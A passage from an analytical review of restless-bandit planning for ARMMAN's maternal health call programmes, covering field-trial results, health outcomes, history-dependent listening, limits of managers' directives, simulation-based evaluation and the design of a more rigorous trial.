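A second trial shows how much the estimates matter. The usual approach trains a model to predict mothers' behaviour as accurately as possible, then uses its predictions to plan calls. Wang and colleagues instead trained the model to make predictions that lead to the calls with the best results, which is called *decision-focused learning*. Its predictions were less accurate but led to better choices, probably because a planner mainly needs to rank mothers correctly near the cutoff for a call. Using ARMMAN's old records, they estimated that 126 calls planned this way over seven weeks would lead mothers to listen to 50 more messages than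 they would with no calls. The estimated gain with the ordinary model was about 15 messages, no more than with random calls.

Verma and colleagues report a follow-up field trial with three groups of 3,000 mothers, two of which got 300 calls a week for six weeks. The group without calls lost 1,765 weeks of listening. The ordinary model prevented 10% of this loss and the decision-focused model prevented 31%, with the same reward and number of calls. This ratio of about three to one is close to what Wang and colleagues estimated from the old records, which is encouraging for tests on past data.

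The ordinary model's result is less encouraging. In the first trial, a planner that Verma and colleagues describe as the same general type prevented 32% of the loss while calling about 3% of its group each week. In the second trial, the ordinary model prevented a much smaller share, even though it called 10% of its group each week. A good result in one trial evidently doesn't guarantee the same result with other mothers.

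Changing the model also affected who got help. In Wang and colleagues' test, mothers who had already given birth received 13% of the calls under the ordinary model and 2.8% under the decision-focused one. A manager who had approved the first allocation could therefore see it change substantially even though the reward stayed the same.

### Does more listening lead to better health?

The 0-or-1 reward assumes that listening is a good stand-in for health. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 34,453 mothers who had registered between October and December 2023. The planner chose 4,495 mothers in one half to receive a call. It also chose 4,495 in the other half, but nobody called them. Interviewers later surveyed about 1,550 of the chosen mothers without knowing which half each was in.

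Among mothers who registered in October and November, 30.6% of those who received a call were still taking calcium after the birth, compared with 24.4% of the others (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098). These are two of 22 comparisons, most of which showed no clear difference. About one of the 22 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if the calls had no effect.

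The most significant result was for a question about the baby's birth weight. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret the question as a test of the mother's knowledge, but they counted "2.5" and "more than 2.5" as correct, so it seems to measure whether the baby had a healthy weight. In both groups, 99% of mothers said they knew the weight.

The comparison also left out mothers who hadn't answered their call, about 23% of those chosen, but couldn't leave out similar mothers from the other list. Mothers who answer calls may be more conscientious about their health in general. The trial gives some evidence that the calls improve health, but much weaker evidence than for their effect on listening.

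Mothers who had registered in December showed no significant difference. They already listened more, even without calls, and Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that further listening added little because the messages repeat important information. If so, the reward should depend on how much a mother has already heard. With a fixed value for each week of listening, some calls will go to mothers whose health they do little to improve.

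### When last week isn't enough

Restless bandits usually have the *Markov property*, meaning a mother's next state depends only on her current state and on whether she gets a call. Lalan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program*, found evidence against this in Kilkari, a programme that ARMMAN runs for the Indian government. Kilkari sends weekly messages to about three million women at a time, and automatically drops a woman who listens to less than a quarter of the messages for six consecutive weeks. A two-state model can't distinguish a woman who has missed one week from a woman who has missed five and is about to lose the service.

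Lalan and colleagues fitted models that use between one and six weeks of history. Using six weeks improved the fit, measured by log-likelihood, by up to 15%. Part of this improvement could come from the extra parameters that a longer history adds to the model.

Differences between women can also make history seem to matter. Suppose half the women listen in 90% of weeks and the other half in 10%, regardless of whether they listened before. A woman who listened last week has an 82% chance of listening next week, and one who listened in both of the last two weeks has an 89% chance, because the second week makes it more likely that she is a keen listener. The results are therefore stronger evidence against a single two-state model for all women than against a separate two-state model for each woman. Kilkari has no demographic data that could help separate the groups.

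A longer history makes the effects of calls even harder to estimate. Six weeks of listening or not listening give 64 possible states, and the planner needs an estimate of a call's effect in each. Lalan and colleagues avoid this by training a neural network to forecast listening from the past four weeks. Their data on home visits came from only 148 women who had confirmed a visit by phone, and they were probably more enthusiastic than average.

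Behaviour can also differ between groups of mothers and change over time. Mate and colleagues estimated their clusters from women who enrolled in mid-2020 and applied them to women who enrolled in early 2021. In the health trial, mothers who registered in December behaved differently from those who registered only one or two months earlier.

### What if the request itself is flawed?

A directive works only if its categories capture relevant differences between people. Under both of Wang and colleagues' models, 94% of the mothers selected for calls were below the poverty line, so an instruction to favour poor mothers would have changed little. In Kilkari, nobody could carry out that instruction because the programme doesn't record income. Even a category that reflects need accurately may not predict benefit, since a high-risk mother who already hears every message may gain nothing from a call.

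Managers can also misread correct statistics. In the first field trial, 31.2% of the silent mothers whom the planner called in the first week were listening by the seventh week, compared with 13.7% of those called in order of enrolment. A manager who read 31.2% as the effect of a call would overestimate it, because some of these mothers would have started listening again anyway. A what-if summary should show each group's results with and without calls.

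Some requests conflict with the programme's rules. Dasgupta and colleagues report that ARMMAN's deployed system calls each mother at most once. If a manager wanted all 71 weekly calls to go to the 597 high-risk mothers in the data that Jain and colleagues used, the programme would run out of such mothers in the ninth week unless more joined. WHIRL's editing step uses only information about who was called in the same week, so its edited record could include repeat calls that break the one-call rule.

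The Whittle index also assumes that a call to one mother doesn't affect another. Mate and colleagues had no evidence of a social network among the mothers. If a mother who was called persuaded her neighbour to listen, the planner would undervalue calling her. A trial would also underestimate the benefit of calls if the neighbour was in the group without them. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole neighbourhoods to each policy.

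### How the simulated tests can mislead

Most evidence for learned rewards comes from simulations that share assumptions with the method they test, such as WHIRL's transition probabilities. These simulations can fairly test whether the software follows a directive, but not predict what will happen to mothers. Similarly, the simulator that Lalan and colleagues call the ground truth is another forecasting model, fitted to the entire dataset, including the part used to train the planner's model. In this simulation, their planner gained 49.6 hours of listening over eight weeks, compared with 31.5 for random choices. The advantage could be smaller in practice if both models have the same errors.

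A simple improvement would be to estimate the planner's probabilities from half of the mothers and the simulator's from the other half. This would reveal chance errors, but not a bias that affects both halves. Another option is *importance sampling*, one of the methods Wang and colleagues used. It gives more weight to past records in which the old policy's decisions match the new policy's, so it needs no model of transitions. Its estimates are noisy, and it can't evaluate decisions that the old policy never made.

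Testing whether a reward matches the manager's wishes requires a different ground truth. This came from the researchers for the Decision-Language Model and from a language model for the Ethiopian study. GPT-4o-mini both labelled DPO-PRO's training data and judged some of its results, so in those results, learning a preference peculiar to GPT-4o-mini would count as a success.

Some of the work has involved real people, but in small numbers or in other roles. The 26 participants in the heart-transplant survey came from academic communities. Jain and colleagues developed WHIRL with ARMMAN's staff and write that it still needs testing with more service call managers in different states.

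### A more informative test

In a better test, managers from several states would write directives for their own programmes. The researchers would use some of these to choose the prompts, step sizes and all other settings, and hold back the rest until the system was finished. Testing it on the held-back directives would show whether the method can handle requests its designers didn't have in mind.

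For each new directive, the managers would then see the group results of several policies without knowing which method produced them. One policy should come from a simple method, such as a fixed bonus for the target group, because a complicated method is worth using only if it does better. The managers should also judge the policies at a budget the researchers hadn't used for fitting. If a manager consistently prefers the learned reward's results there too, the reward probably reflects her priorities and not just one list of calls.

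Finally, the programme would randomly assign mothers to the old reward, the learned reward or the simple alternative, with the same number of calls for each group. It would measure calls, listening and health separately for each category of mothers, including categories the directive didn't mention. Making a small share of the calls at random would keep the estimates of the calls' effects up to date.

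Such a trial could check quickly whether the right groups get the calls, but measuring the benefit would take many more mothers. The first field trial found a difference of 0.082 lost weeks per mother between planned calls and no calls, and its p-value implies a standard error of about 0.041. To have an 80% chance of detecting the same difference, a trial would need nearly 15,000 mothers in each group. Two calling policies probably differ by less than calls and no calls do, and the same chance of detecting half of 0.082 weeks would require nearly 60,000 mothers in each group.

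The researchers could reduce these numbers by comparing only the mothers whom one policy would call and the other would not, since the others mostly add noise. Dasgupta and colleagues listed the mothers whom the planner would have called, and researchers could identify the mothers for this comparison in the same way.
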